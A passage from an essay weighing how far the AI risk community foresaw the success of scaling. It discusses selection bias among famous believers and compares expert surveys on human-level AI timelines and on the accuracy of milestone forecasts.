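Counting only famous believers overstates the AI risk community's share of credit if its members were more likely than other believers to become famous. Suppose 100 people in 2010 expected large networks to become generally intelligent, and 10 of them had ties to the AI risk community. If those ties helped with raising money, 3 of the 10 might have ended up leading famous laboratories, compared with 2 of the other 90. The community would then make up 60% of the famous believers but only 10% of all believers.

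The numbers are invented, but ties of this kind did help at least once, when Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel. Gwern's list also fits the pattern that such a bias would produce. The three men with some claim to be AI risk thinkers all helped found a leading laboratory, while the two listed mainly for their writing and research, Moravec and Schmidhuber, are both outsiders. Five people are too few to prove anything, but the bias would affect writers less, because a written forecast survives even if its author's company fails.

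Fear could also have lowered the count. Someone who expected scaling to work and dreaded the result had a good reason not to build a large network, and perhaps not to tell others that it would work. Such a person would leave no company or famous paper behind, so the AI risk community might have had more foresight than its record shows. This argument is convenient, though, because any group could explain a lack of successful forecasts by saying that its members had kept quiet. A private letter or email from before 2012 containing such a forecast would be much better evidence, but none has come to light.

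### What surveys show about expert opinion

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they record the answers of people who never became famous, including those who turned out to be wrong. Several surveys included a question about when human-level AI would arrive.

Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), he asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe interfered. LessWrong published his interview with Legg, part of the same series, in 2011.

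Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had asked participants at a machine intelligence conference a similar question that January, and *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) reports the results. Bostrom and Vincent Müller later surveyed the hundred most cited living AI scientists. Muehlhauser considered this the only survey whose respondents were mostly AI scientists and were chosen by an objective criterion that didn't favour people already enthusiastic about human-level AI.

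| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Kruel's experts, 2011–2012 (median) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| January 2011 conference (median) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Most cited AI scientists, published 2014 (median) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Legg's dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of human-level AI are each just seven years earlier than those of Kruel's typical expert. Two members of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the conference participants, whose 50% date was fifteen years later than that of Kruel's experts. These forecasts give no sign that people close to the AI risk community expected human-level AI unusually early.

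Kruel's experts are not a representative sample of machine learning researchers, however. Only 20 of the 37 gave all three dates, and people with no clear opinion were presumably more likely to refuse. AI Impacts classified 27 interviewees whose answers were detailed enough, and 10 of them worked specifically on AGI. People who think AGI is centuries away seldom choose that work. Kruel's definition was also lenient, since it allowed the AI to be better than humans at some things and worse at others. AI systems in 2026 are close enough to his description that 2035 may turn out to be too late an estimate.

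Kruel also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Most respondents seem to have found this implausible. Paul Cohen put the chance near zero, and Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, an exception, thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. So most of these experts expected human-level AI within a few decades but saw little to fear from it. Anyone who credits the AI risk community for expecting powerful AI should give these experts the same credit. The community's distinctive opinion was that AI is something to fear, and the success of scaling does not confirm that.

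Grace's 2016 survey is closer to a sample of the mainstream. She asked experts about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. When Alexander checked the answers in 2023, the experts' median dates had been too early for six milestones, too late for another six, and correct to the year for two, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a high school history essay. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only for the video game Angry Birds, which they were confident AI would have mastered by then.

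AI researchers did much worse when Grace asked about human-level AI. In one question, she asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. In another, she asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the median was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that most respondents didn't have a settled view. This supports Gwern's complaint that AI researchers had no coherent model of AI progress, though many LessWrong readers might also have answered inconsistently.

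Even the accurate milestone forecasts may have been partly luck. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the typical researcher expected AI to write school essays in 2025. ChatGPT arrived about three months later and met five of the milestones, which the respondents had thought were four to ten years away. They also predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved back by three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, and would have picked a similar number whenever they were asked.

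Some of their 2016 forecasts look worse now than when Alexander graded them. They expected that in 2051 AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, but AI systems were solving nearly all of its problems by the end of 2025.

The mainstream was therefore fairly good at forecasting narrow tasks a few years ahead in 2016, poor at it in 2022, and inconsistent about human-level AI. We can't tell from these surveys what the typical researcher thought about scaling in 2010, because they covered when human-level AI would arrive, not what would produce it. Somebody who answered 2050 might have been expecting larger neural networks, a simulated brain, or a method nobody had invented yet.
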